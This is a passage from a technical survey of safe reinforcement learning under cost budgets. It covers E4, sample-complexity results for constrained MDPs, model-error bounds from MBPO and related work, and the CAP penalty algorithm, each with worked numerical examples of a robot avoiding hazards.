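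HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this limitation of expected costs in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, warning that a system using their method could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. In a power grid, that might be enough to trip the breakers.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use a stricter measure that adds up the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold at each step, so a safe step cannot offset a dangerous one. Their algorithm initially treats every action as safe and learns which states lead to danger. Its total violation grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of steps. For 100 states and a million steps, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per step, before constants and logarithms. A learner that starts with no knowledge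 of the dangers can't avoid all violations, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth.

### E4 in the states it knows

E4 (Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape) extends Kearns and Singh's E3 and keeps its division of states into known and unknown. E3 has no cost budget and explores unknown states freely. E4 is meant for an agent that gets no resets and must stay within its budget throughout its lifetime.

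The theory starts from a Constrained Simulation Lemma, which extends Kearns and Singh's proof to costs. Their tolerance ε applies to both return and cost, and serves as the slack Δ.

Within the known states, E4 plans in a model that ends the run, with no further reward or cost, as soon as the agent enters an unknown state. In this model, it computes an exploitation policy that collects reward and an exploration policy that tries to reach an unknown state. Bossens and Bishop prove that, as in E3, at least one of them is useful. If exploration is needed, some policy that keeps to the budget reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability greater than ε divided by the largest possible return. For ε = 1 this lower bound is only 1%, so the agent may need many attempts.

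Both policies have to keep their model cost within a reduced budget l ≤ d − 2ε. One ε covers the model error. The other covers the end of the run, because E4 plans only T steps ahead, with

T = 1/(1−γ) × ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

For ε = 1, T is 461 steps. The later steps have a total discounted weight of about 1, so ignoring them can leave out a cost of at most ε. The real cost within the known states is therefore at most l + 2ε, which is at most d. With a budget of 10, the planner may use 8.

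The planner also needs to find a policy that fits the lowered budget. The model may overestimate a policy's cost by ε, so Bossens and Bishop guarantee success only if some policy has a real cost of at most d − 3ε, which is 7 here. For the return, they assume that the best policy under this stricter limit earns within ε of the best policy under the full budget. This assumption fails in the two-route example with a hazard of 1 in 5,000. Each unit of budget there adds about 3.3 units of return, so lowering the limit from 10 to 7 reduces the return by about 10 units, not 1. The agent still stays within its budget in such cases, because only the return guarantee depends on the assumption.

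### Escaping from the unknown states

The simulation lemma doesn't help in unknown states, because the model may be arbitrarily wrong there. E4 therefore assigns the maximum cost to every step and uses a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high probability. It computes an escape policy that, even in the worst case in this set, leads back to the known states before a separate escape budget d′ runs out.

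The agent explores before it escapes. At each step it takes the action it has tried least often in its current state, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. Before each step, E4 adds the cost so far to the worst-case cost of escaping one step later. Once this sum is within one step's maximum cost of d′, the agent stops wandering and follows the escape policy. After it returns to the known states, it follows a safe return policy, which incurs very little cost, for T steps before exploring again.

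All of these activities draw on the same overall budget. Let D be the diameter, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route. If d″ is the budget for the known states and d_s the allowance for a safe return, the conditions in the proof require

d″ + 2d_s ≤ d + ε − (D + 1)

when the largest per-step cost is 1. Suppose D is only 3, with d = 10 and ε = 1. The left side can then be at most 7. The smallest possible d_s is 1, which requires a robot that can wait for 461 steps without touching anything. This leaves d″ = 5, and subtracting 2ε leaves a planning budget of l = 3. While it explores, the agent may thus use less than a third of its budget to earn reward. Bossens and Bishop suggest raising d″ towards d once most states are known.

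A larger diameter makes the conditions impossible to meet. Bossens and Bishop illustrate E4 with a grid of 10 by 10 cells, five actions, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, in which bumping into a wall incurs a cost of 1. Opposite corners of the grid are 18 moves apart, but ten steps at maximum cost would use up the budget. They acknowledge that the diameter of their grid is too large, but they think the condition can be relaxed when the agent can retrace its steps, because the way out is then about as long as the way in. That is plausible for a grid, but the theorem does not cover the relaxed condition.

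The escape policy also needs a good set of possible transition probabilities, but the agent has hardly any data on unknown states from which to build one. A standard formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives the set's radius, measured as L1 distance from the estimated probabilities. With 100 states and five actions, this radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, until the agent has tried an action almost 40 times. Until then the set excludes nothing, and in the worst case the agent never escapes. In the grid example, the missing knowledge comes from an expert who knows how moves work away from the walls, that opposite walls are at least five steps apart, and that moves fail at most 10% of the time (the real rate is 5%). E4's safety during early exploration therefore depends more on this prior knowledge than on the simulation lemma.

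### How many visits make a state known

E4 inherits E3's visit count, which grows with (S·T·G/ε)⁴ for S states and a largest possible discounted total of G = 100. For 100 states and ε = 1 this is

(100 × 461 × 100)⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁶

At a thousand steps per second, visiting a single state this often would take about 10¹⁶ years.

Bossens and Bishop also work out the constants. The model's transition probabilities must be accurate to within (ε/(S·T·G))²/144, which multiplies the required number of visits by 144², or 20,736. With five actions and a 5% chance of failure, the total is about 9 × 10³¹ visits per state.

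A larger ε reduces the number but uses up the budget:

| Tolerance ε | Planning budget d − 2ε | Real cost that some policy must achieve, d − 3ε | Visits per state, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

When ε is above 3.3, the lowered budget in the third column is negative, so no policy can meet it, because no policy can have a negative cost. Bossens and Bishop propose several ways to reduce the number of visits, such as starting with a large ε and lowering it later, or using a statistical inequality that gives tighter bounds when variance is low. In their example, that inequality reduces the number of visits by a factor of 24, which is negligible on this scale.

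A newer simulation lemma would help far more. A slack of 1 takes about 3.9 billion tries of each action in each state, by the calculation based on Jamieson's proof. This is still impractical for a robot, but about 17 orders of magnitude below E4's figure. Neither the reduced budget nor the escape policy seems to depend on the old version of the lemma. E4's visit count is therefore so large mostly because of the proof that Bossens and Bishop adopted, and it is weak evidence of how hard it is to explore within a budget.

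### Small violations or none

Other researchers have studied how little data is enough to learn a good policy in a CMDP. Their results depend heavily on whether the learned policy may slightly exceed its budget. Relaxed feasibility allows an expected cost of up to d + ε, while strict feasibility allows at most d. In both cases, the policy's return must be within ε of the best possible.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues allow a violation of up to ε. They consider undiscounted runs of H steps and let the learner sample any action in any state. The estimated model may have no policy that meets the constraint, even if the real environment has one, so their algorithm does the opposite of tightening by searching all models consistent with the data and planning in the most favourable one. The number of samples grows with S²AH³/ε², where A is the number of actions, and only with the logarithm of the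 number of constraints. They attribute the square of S to needing a guarantee that covers all policies at once.

The constants are large here too. With 100 states and runs of 100 steps, the theorem applies only for ε below 0.22. For ε = 0.2, five actions and 95% confidence, the full formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples.

Vaswani and colleagues removed one factor of S by limiting the policies that their algorithm can choose from. The algorithm solves an ordinary MDP in which the reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ if the resulting policy is over budget, lowers λ if it is under, and returns a mixture of all the policies it found. Since λ can take only a finite set of values, the statistical guarantee has to cover just one optimal policy for each value instead of every possible policy. Small random changes to the rewards ensure that each MDP has a single best policy.

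For relaxed feasibility, this algorithm needs as much data as learning without any constraint, up to constants and logarithms. It plans with a slightly larger budget, 10.375 for d = 10 and ε = 1, so that the best real policy does not look infeasible. For strict feasibility, it lowers the budget very slightly. With ε = 1 and ξ = 10, the proof uses a reduction of 0.0025, because a larger one could reduce the return too much. The model must then predict the learned policy's cost to within 0.002. The data requirement rises by a factor of 1/((1−γ)ξ)², which is 100 for ξ = 10 and 10,000 for ξ = 1.

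These results still assume that the learner can sample any state at will. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) drop this assumption in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their agent has to act through complete runs, starting afresh after each one. For strict feasibility, they lower the budget by Δ = ξε/(2H), which takes it from 10 to 9.95 if H = 100, ε = 1 and ξ = 10. This lowers the return by at most (Δ/ξ)H per run, which is 0.5 here. The formula has one Δ instead of two because they compare policies only in the real environment and account for the model error separately.

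The table compares these results for 100 states, five actions, a horizon of 100 steps, ε = 1 and ξ = 10. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the requirements scale.

| Result | Growth of the data requirement | Amount | Violation by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossens and Bishop | T(G/ε)S(STG/ε)⁴ | 2 × 10³³ steps | none |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | 5 × 10¹⁰ samples | up to ε |
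| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 5 × 10⁸ samples | up to ε |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ξ²) | 5 × 10¹⁰ samples | none |
| Liu and colleagues, relaxed | SAH³/ε² | 5 × 10⁸ runs | up to ε |
| Liu and colleagues, strict | SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) | 5 × 10¹⁰ runs | none |

At one step per second, the 5 × 10⁸ runs in the relaxed case would take about 1,600 years, and the strict case would take a hundred times as long. Liu and colleagues also let the transition probabilities change from step to step within a run, so their agent has more to learn.

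E4 solves a harder problem than the others because its agent gets no resets and must respect the budget while it learns. In the work of Liu and colleagues, "none" applies only to the policy the algorithm finally returns. This policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, and its expected cost is the average of theirs. Some of those policies, particularly early ones, may be well over budget, since the algorithm is designed to underestimate costs in places it has rarely visited. This makes the early runs the most dangerous when a robot learns among people.

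Later papers apply the same approach to other kinds of CMDP. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) considers average reward per step instead of a discounted sum and tightens the constraint by εξ/32. With several constraints, a single policy must have room to spare on all of them. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) therefore defines the Slater constant by the constraint on which the policy has the least room. This constant can be tiny even if each constraint is easy to satisfy alone.

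A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on ξ. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of CMDPs on which every algorithm that guarantees zero violation needs data in proportion to SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ξ²), the same rate as their own method. Halving ξ quadruples the data needed, so algorithms need the most data when even the safest policy is close to the limit.

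## Averaging the error over the states a policy visits: Model-Based Policy Optimization

The classical lemma uses the model's largest error. An exact formula for the gap between real and model cost instead averages the error over the states the robot visits. This average must be taken over the states the new policy visits, but the data usually come from an older policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) analysed this problem in *When to Trust Your Model* and used the results to build an algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO).

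### An exact formula for the gap

Imagine a run that follows the real dynamics for t steps and the model from then on. If t = 0, its expected cost is Ĉ(π), and as t grows, its expected cost approaches C(π). Raising t by one changes a single transition: the robot now leaves its state at step t according to P instead of P̂, and then continues in the model as before. The expected cost changes by γ^(t+1) times the average, over the real states and actions at step t, of

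b(s,a) = Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′)

When these changes are added up over all t, the intermediate runs cancel, which leaves

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = γ/(1−γ) × (average of b over the real occupancy)

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation for runs of fixed length, and *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) gives a short matrix proof. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on a run's whole history. This matters for constraints because a robot that tracks how much of its budget it has used is following such a policy.

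Exchanging the roles of model and reality gives a second formula, which is Jamieson's matrix formula written as an average:

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = γ/(1−γ) × (average of Σ [P − P̂] V over the model occupancy)

Both formulas give 49.75 for the robot that circles a hall and gets caught on a shelf with probability 0.01 per step. In reality the robot spends 50.25% of its discounted time in the hall, and the model's future costs in the hall and at the shelf are 0 and 100, so the real-occupancy formula gives 99 × 0.5025 × 0.01 × 100 = 49.75. In the model the robot spends all its time in the hall, but the real future costs are 49.75 and 100, a difference of 50.25, so the model-occupancy formula gives 99 × 1 × 0.01 × 50.25 = 49.75. The classical slack is 99 because it combines the larger factor from each formula, an occupancy of 1 and a cost difference of 100.

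### What a designer can compute before deployment

Neither formula is fully computable in advance, since both contain the real transition probabilities P. The real-occupancy formula has the advantage that V̂ comes from the model, but its average runs over states the robot will visit only once it is deployed. For the model-occupancy formula, a designer can find the occupancy by simulation. The real future costs V are unknown, but they lie between 0 and 100. If u(s,a) is an upper limit on the total variation (TV) error for each state and action, then

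Δ = γ/(1−γ)² × (average of u over the model occupancy)

which is 9,900 times the average at γ = 0.99. This slack is available before deployment, provided that u is, and an algorithm can add it to the predicted cost step by step as a penalty.

Suppose the model is exact except in one storeroom, where its TV error is 1, and the robot spends 0.05% of its discounted time there in the model. The slack is then 9,900 × 0.0005 = 4.95, whereas Lobel and Parr's formula gives 99 because it uses the largest error. For a budget of 10, the average error has to stay below about 0.001. The classical lemma applies roughly the same limit to every state and action, but here the error can be large in places the robot rarely visits.

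A model can rank policies correctly even when the slack is large. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* subtracts the formula for one policy from the formula for another and shows that the model's error in comparing them depends only on the difference between their two averages. A model that understates every policy's cost by 5 therefore ranks them all correctly. But under that model, policies that really cost 15 appear to meet a budget of 10, because a constraint compares each policy's cost with a fixed number and the error doesn't cancel.

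### From the data to a new policy

Engineers measure the model's error on recorded data, which rarely match the new policy's occupancy. In the two-route example, the optimized policy chooses the loading bay on 80% of runs, and the model omits a 1 in 5,000 chance per step of snagging on a packing strap there. Suppose the robot spent only 5% of its time in the loading bay while collecting data. The average TV error on the data is then 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001. Multiplying by 9,900 gives a slack of 0.1 and an apparent upper limit of 10.1 on the real cost, but the real cost is 11.4.

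The correction is a coverage ratio, the largest ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the data's share for any state and action. In the loading bay it is at most 0.80/0.05 = 16, and elsewhere it does not matter because the model is exact. The corrected slack is 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, which covers the true gap of 1.4. If the data contain no visits to the bay, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) makes this point about robots that learn from demonstrations. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they provide little evidence of whether the model is accurate where the robot has to recover from one.

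For a guarantee to hold for every policy, the ratio must be large enough for all of them. With 100 states, five actions and perfectly even data, each state-action pair has a share of 1/500, while some policy may spend nearly all its time in one pair. The ratio can then approach 500, and the average error on the data must be below 0.000002 for a budget of 10. An error of 0.001 in a single pair is enough to reach that limit, so averaging improves on the classical lemma only if the guarantee is restricted to a smaller set of policies.

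The ratio also has a practical drawback, because it depends on the new policy's real occupancy, which nobody knows before deployment. The action probabilities of both policies are known, however. Let ε_π be the largest TV distance, over all states, between the actions of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's TV error averaged over the states the old policy visits at a given step, for the step where this average is largest. Janner and colleagues prove a lower limit on the real return, and their proof limits the gap in both directions. For costs between 0 and 1 it therefore gives

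C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4ε_π/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99 the slack is 19,800 ε_m + 40,000 ε_π. To keep the slack within a budget of 10, ε_m can be at most 0.0005 if the policy does not change. If instead the model is perfect on the old policy's data, the new policy can choose a different action from the old one at most once in 4,000 steps.

Even with no measured model error, the bound needs a slack for the change of policy, because the model can be wrong about actions the old policy never took. Suppose the old policy never turned towards the shelf in the hall and the new one does so on 1% of steps. The model has no data on this turn and treats it as harmless, but the real robot gets caught. Then ε_m is 0 and ε_π is 0.01, yet the real cost is 49.75 and the cost under the model is zero. MBPO's term for the change of policy is larger than it needs to be, though. For small changes, the gap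 between the two costs in this example is close to 9,900 ε_π, a quarter of the bound.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, remove part of the excess. They replace the maxima over states and steps with averages, and their slack at γ = 0.99 is

9,900 ε_m + 10,000 (ε₁ + ε₂)

Here ε_m is the model's average error over the old policy's real occupancy. The difference between the policies appears twice, as ε₁, its average over the states the old policy visited in reality, and as ε₂, its average over the states the new policy visits in the model. Before deployment, a designer can measure ε₁ on recorded data and ε₂ in simulation.

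ε_m is harder to estimate because TV distance is difficult to measure directly. Models that predict probabilities usually learn by maximum likelihood, which reduces a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The survey by Luo and colleagues includes a version of the lemma that uses KL throughout. With an unchanged policy and a budget of 10, this version requires an average KL divergence below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Because of the square root, halving the slack requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter.

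### One horizon factor or two

Jiang describes the error in the simulation lemma as linear in the horizon and Luo and colleagues call it quadratic, but they are describing the same bound. Jiang writes it as V_max/(1−γ) times the average L1 error, where V_max is the largest possible return. If rewards per step are at most 1, V_max is 1/(1−γ), which makes the bound quadratic in the horizon.

Whether the slack grows linearly with the horizon depends on what stays fixed. As a share of the largest possible cost, the slack is γ/(1−γ) times the average TV error, which grows linearly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this scale. It assumes a total reward between 0 and 1 and bounds the error from the model's transitions by H times the one-step error, capped at 1. With 100 steps and a TV error of 0.001, the bound is a tenth of the largest possible total, or 10 out of 100 in the units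 used here. If the budget stays at 10 as the horizon grows, the slack grows quadratically relative to the budget.

Other powers of the horizon can be misleading too. One bound by Dann and colleagues has a single visible factor of 1/(1−γ) and a coverage constant κ, but κ is at least 100 because it compares occupancies that add up to 100 with data shares that add up to 1. Another of their bounds has a power of 3/2 because the KL divergence under its square root is summed over the run rather than averaged. Both bounds become quadratic in the horizon when the occupancies are rescaled to add up to 1 and the KL divergence is averaged.

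Jiang considers linear growth the best that any method learning from single transitions can achieve in general, and notes that popular model-free methods often do worse in planning. Jiang therefore suspects that the one-step error, rather than the horizon, explains why learned models have a reputation for compounding errors, because training on squared error does not necessarily make the TV error small.

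### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO limits how long errors can compound by simulating short stretches instead of whole runs. The algorithm picks a state from the recorded real data, simulates k steps from there under the current policy, then repeats from another recorded state. Janner and colleagues call each of these simulations a branched rollout. The model consists of seven neural networks, each predicting a Gaussian distribution for the next state and reward, and the algorithm picks one of them at random for each prediction. For every real step, the algorithm generates 400 branched rollouts and updates the policy 20 to 40 times.

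Let C_b(π) be the cost computed from branched rollouts. The bound, restated for costs, is

C(π) ≤ C_b(π) + 2 [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

At γ = 0.99 the slack simplifies to

20,000 × 0.99^k × ε_π + 400(k+1) ε_π + 200k ε_m

The part with 0.99^k shrinks as rollouts get longer, because more of the simulated behaviour comes from the new policy instead of the old one. The other parts grow, because each extra step can add model error.

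The optimal rollout length is zero, so the bound, taken literally, implies that the agent should not use its model at all. The first simulated step reduces the shrinking part of the bound by 200 ε_π, and later steps reduce it by less. Every step adds 400 ε_π + 200 ε_m to the rest of the bound. Even if ε_m is zero, each step therefore adds at least twice as much as it removes. The same holds for every discount factor, since each step removes at most 2ε_π/(1−γ) and adds at least 4ε_π/(1−γ).

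This pessimism comes from using ε_m + 2ε_π for the model's error on the new policy's states, which means assuming that the model may be completely wrong wherever the new policy departs from the old one. Neural networks often generalize better than that, so Janner and colleagues measured how much better. They trained a model on data from one policy, continued to optimize the policy, and tested the model on each later policy without retraining it. The model's error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

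They then replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with a measured error ε_m′, which they approximate as ε_m plus ε_π times the measured slope. The slack becomes

20,000 × 0.99^k × ε_π + 200k ε_m′

The first simulated step now subtracts 200 ε_π from the error bound and adds 200 ε_m′, so using the model tightens the bound if ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. The next table uses ε_m = 0.0002, a policy that changes one action in 1,000, and a slope of 0.3, so ε_m′ is 0.0005.

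| Rollout length k | Slack with the worst-case error | Slack with the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| 15 | 24.2 | 18.7 |
| 69 | 40.8 | 16.9 |

With the measured error, the best rollout length is 69 steps, but the slack is still well above the budget of 10. For full rollouts from the start, the slack is 44 under MBPO's bound and 22 under Fan and Ramadge's. In every case, most of the slack comes from the change of policy, although that change affects only one action in 1,000.

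When policies are this similar, a designer hardly needs a model. Fan and Ramadge show that the real costs of two policies differ by at most 10,000 ε₁. If the old policy has a measured cost of 5, a new policy is guaranteed to meet a budget of 10 as long as it differs from the old one in at most one action in 2,000, on average over the states the old policy visits.

### What the experiments support

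MBPO works far better than its bound would suggest. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic, a model-free method, did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to learn from, although shorter ones gave better policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate.

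These experiments concern returns, and their results do not transfer directly to a constraint. The slope is an average along the path of one optimization, not an upper limit, and a hazard of 1 in 5,000 barely changes an average prediction error. Measuring the slope also requires real data from the later policies, which a designer wants to check before running. Janner and colleagues also found that model returns tended to be lower than real returns, so the policies were not exploiting the model. This is reassuring for rewards, but a model that underestimates reward can also underestimate cost.

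Fan and Ramadge object that MBPO's theory covers random transitions, but the benchmarks have deterministic ones, where even a slightly wrong prediction can have a TV error of 1. Their own bound for branched rollouts uses a second, smaller discount factor β, so a rollout lasts 1/(1−β) steps on average. They suggest β = 0.9 for these benchmarks. With that value and random transitions, the factor multiplying the model error falls from 9,900 to 900.

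But the bound also contains the term β/(γ−β), because rollouts that start from visited states do not have quite the same occupancy as full runs. For γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, this term is exactly 10, which uses up the whole budget even if the model is perfect and the policy has not changed. With β = 0.5, which gives rollouts of two steps on average, the term falls to 1.02 and the factor on the model error falls to 100. A model error of 0.01 then adds only 1 to the slack, but the change of policy is still multiplied by about 10,000. With short rollouts, the model can therefore be less accurate, but the new policy must stay just as close to the old one.

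### Guarantees that do not grow with the horizon

Researchers have also studied how the number of runs an agent needs grows with the horizon, the length of each run. Some had conjectured that this number must grow polynomially with the horizon, even if the total reward of a run is always between 0 and 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* The number of runs their algorithm needs grows only as a power of the horizon's logarithm.

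Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, obtain similar results from a standard recipe. The agent keeps every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one and then plans with the set. If it has only a fixed set of recorded runs, it chooses the policy with the best worst case over these models. Its return falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most an amount of the order of

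√(B·Var·L/N) + B·L/N

Here N is the number of recorded runs, B is a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy, Var is the variance of that policy's total reward, and L is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of candidate models to the permitted failure probability. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

This does not contradict Lobel and Parr's worst case, where the one-step error stays fixed as the horizon grows. Here the number of runs is fixed, and longer runs contain more transitions to learn from. A robot that circles the hall for 1,000 steps tests the shelf ten times as often as one that circles for 100. The result therefore requires the transition probabilities to be the same at every step. It also requires the true dynamics to be among the candidates.

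The usual argument bounds the difference between two averages by multiplying the distance between the distributions by the largest possible value, so a policy that almost never incurs a cost gets no tighter a bound than one that often does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use an inequality that gives a smaller bound when one of the distributions has a small variance. For a total between 0 and 1, the variance is never larger than the mean, so a small expected total guarantees a small variance. They point out that such bounds make more sense for costs than for rewards, and expect their results to carry over.

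If they do, rare costs need less data. Dividing total cost by 100 puts it between 0 and 1 and turns a slack of 1 into 0.01. Suppose B is 10, there are a million candidate models, and the designer wants 95% confidence. Leaving out constants, the largest possible variance, 0.25, requires about 450,000 runs. A comparison policy with an expected cost of 10 requires at most about 180,000, and one with an expected cost of 1 requires at most about 44,000. The number of runs never falls below about 17,000, because the term B·L/N does not depend on the variance.

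The size of the candidate set matters more. If the designer knows only that there are 100 states and five actions, the corresponding bound requires more than a billion runs of 100 steps, even for a policy whose cost never varies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that having to plan over a whole set of models makes their algorithms computationally intractable.

The theorem compares a policy with the best alternative and does not address a budget. The same set of models could also be used to enforce a constraint if, as in the approach of Sun and colleagues, a policy must stay within budget under every model in the set. The amount of data then determines how much return the policy gives up by being this cautious. The weak point is the list of candidate models, because more runs cannot add something that all of them leave out, such as a packing strap in the loading bay.

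### Training the model against an adversary

Dann and colleagues train the model against the policies that would exploit its errors, using a game in which one player chooses a policy with the largest gap between real and simulated value and the other adjusts the model to reduce that gap. Since the gap is an average of one-step errors over the real occupancy, they can approximate the search for such a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environment, with the model's one-step error as the reward. They then use the data this policy collects to improve the model where it is weakest. In tests on five simulated control tasks, the method reduced errors in sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training, although the average error over all states rose on one task, a pendulum. In another experiment, policies trained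 only in the learned simulators came close to the best real performance on four tasks, while simulators trained in the usual way failed on three of them. However, halving the error halves the slack at best, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that coverage remains the bottleneck. The method also has to collect real data where the model is wrong, which in a building full of people would mean sending the robot towards the hazards its model predicts least accurately.

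## Adding a penalty to predicted costs: the CAP algorithm

If an algorithm has an upper limit u(s,a) on the model's total variation (TV) error for every state and action, it can add the slack to the predicted cost one step at a time. This raises the predicted cost more at steps where the model may be wrong than at steps where it is reliable, so the choice of policy accounts for possible model error. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) builds the CAP algorithm on this idea.

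### The Cost Simulation Lemma

CAP's lemma measures one-step error with an integral probability metric, a general kind of distance that includes TV and Wasserstein. The metric uses a set of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible next state. It is the largest difference, over all functions in the set, between a function's average under the real distribution and its average under the model's.

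At the mouth of the corridor, the robot gets wedged with probability 0.15 in reality and 0.10 in the model. If the test functions can take any values between 0 and 1, the function that is 1 for wedged and 0 for free gives the largest difference in expected value, which is 0.05, the TV distance. If the functions can instead change by at most one unit per metre, the largest difference comes from a function that is 0.5 for wedged and 0 for free, because the two states are half a metre apart. The difference is then 0.025, the Wasserstein distance in metres.

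The Cost Simulation Lemma assumes that every policy's expected future cost V is a test function multiplied by some constant β. It then gives

C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ γβ/(1−γ) × (average of the metric over the model occupancy)

The proof takes the exact formula for the gap, averaged over the model occupancy, and replaces the unknown V with the worst test function. One line of the printed proof mixes up the real and modelled future costs and drops a factor of 1/(1−γ), but the lemma is correct. With per-step costs between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 100, so test functions between 0 and 1 and β = 100 are enough, and the factor is again 9,900. For the Wasserstein distance, β is the steepest rate at which future cost can change with position. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) consider this smoothness assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting. Their paper, *MOPO*, contains the analysis of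 returns that Ma and colleagues adapted to costs.

Both papers use test functions between −1 and 1 and call the resulting metric TV, but it is the L1 distance, which is twice as large. For example, a function that is 1 for wedged and −1 for free gives 0.10, while TV is 0.05. The error is harmless when costs are never negative, because only the range of V matters. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, show that for functions between 0 and D the largest difference is D/2 times the L1 distance, or D times TV. If per-step costs could range from −1 to 1, V would have a range of 200 and the slack would have to double.

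### The penalized linear program

For finitely many states and actions, CAP finds its policy by linear programming. The unknowns are the occupancy shares ρ(s,a):

maximize 1/(1−γ) × Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to 1/(1−γ) × Σ ρ(s,a) [c(s,a) + γβ u(s,a)] ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σ ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P̂(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. In the last line, the left sum is over actions and the right sum is over previous states and actions. This line requires the time spent in each state to match the rate at which the robot arrives there, so that some policy could produce these shares in the model. With 100 states and four actions, the program has 400 unknowns and 101 constraints, which is small for a standard solver.

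If a policy's penalized cost is within the budget d, its real cost is too. By the lemma, its real cost is at most its model cost plus 9,900 times the average TV error over its model occupancy. Since u is at least as large as the TV error everywhere, this bound is at most the penalized cost, which the program keeps at or below d. The argument needs no coverage ratio because the average is over the model occupancy, which the solver can compute.

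In each state, the probability of an action is its share ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of the shares of all actions in that state. Ma and colleagues treat always choosing the action with the largest share as equivalent when the optimal policy is unique, but a unique optimal policy may still need to choose at random. If a robot should take a risky route on two runs out of three, always choosing the largest share would make it take that route every time, and it could exceed its budget.

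### A different slack for every policy

Budget tightening subtracts the same slack for every policy, so an error in one storeroom tightens the limit even for a policy that never goes there. CAP gives each policy its own slack, which depends on where that policy goes in the model.

In the earlier two-route example, the model omits a hazard in the loading bay and is exact in the back hallway. Suppose the designer knows this and sets u to the size of the hazard in the bay and to zero in the hallway. For a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 99 × 0.001 = 0.099 per step. The penalized cost of always using the bay rises from 12 to 21.9, while the hallway's stays at 2. The program then sends the robot to the bay on 40% of runs.

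| Real hazard per step in the bay | Runs in the bay, uniform tightening | Runs in the bay, penalty | Real cost with penalty | Return lost by tightening | Return lost by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 61% | 67% | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 33% | 54% | 9.6 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | no policy left | 40% | 9.2 | everything | 1.4 |

The advantage depends on knowing where the model is reliable. If u is the same everywhere, every policy gets the same classical slack, which is slightly worse than Lobel and Parr's.

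A penalty is also less restrictive than a ban on uncertain states, such as the one in E4, where the planner ends the run as soon as the robot enters an unknown state. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. At γ = 0.99, a single step with u = 0.05 at the start of a run adds 4.95 to the penalized cost, so a budget of 10 allows two such steps.

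### How much data the penalty needs

The program requires a known u for every state and action. If the model comes from counting, u can come from a statistical inequality. For n recorded visits to a state-action pair, Ma and colleagues set

u(s,a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8n) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their theorem states that with probability at least 1−δ, every policy that satisfies the penalized constraint satisfies the real one.

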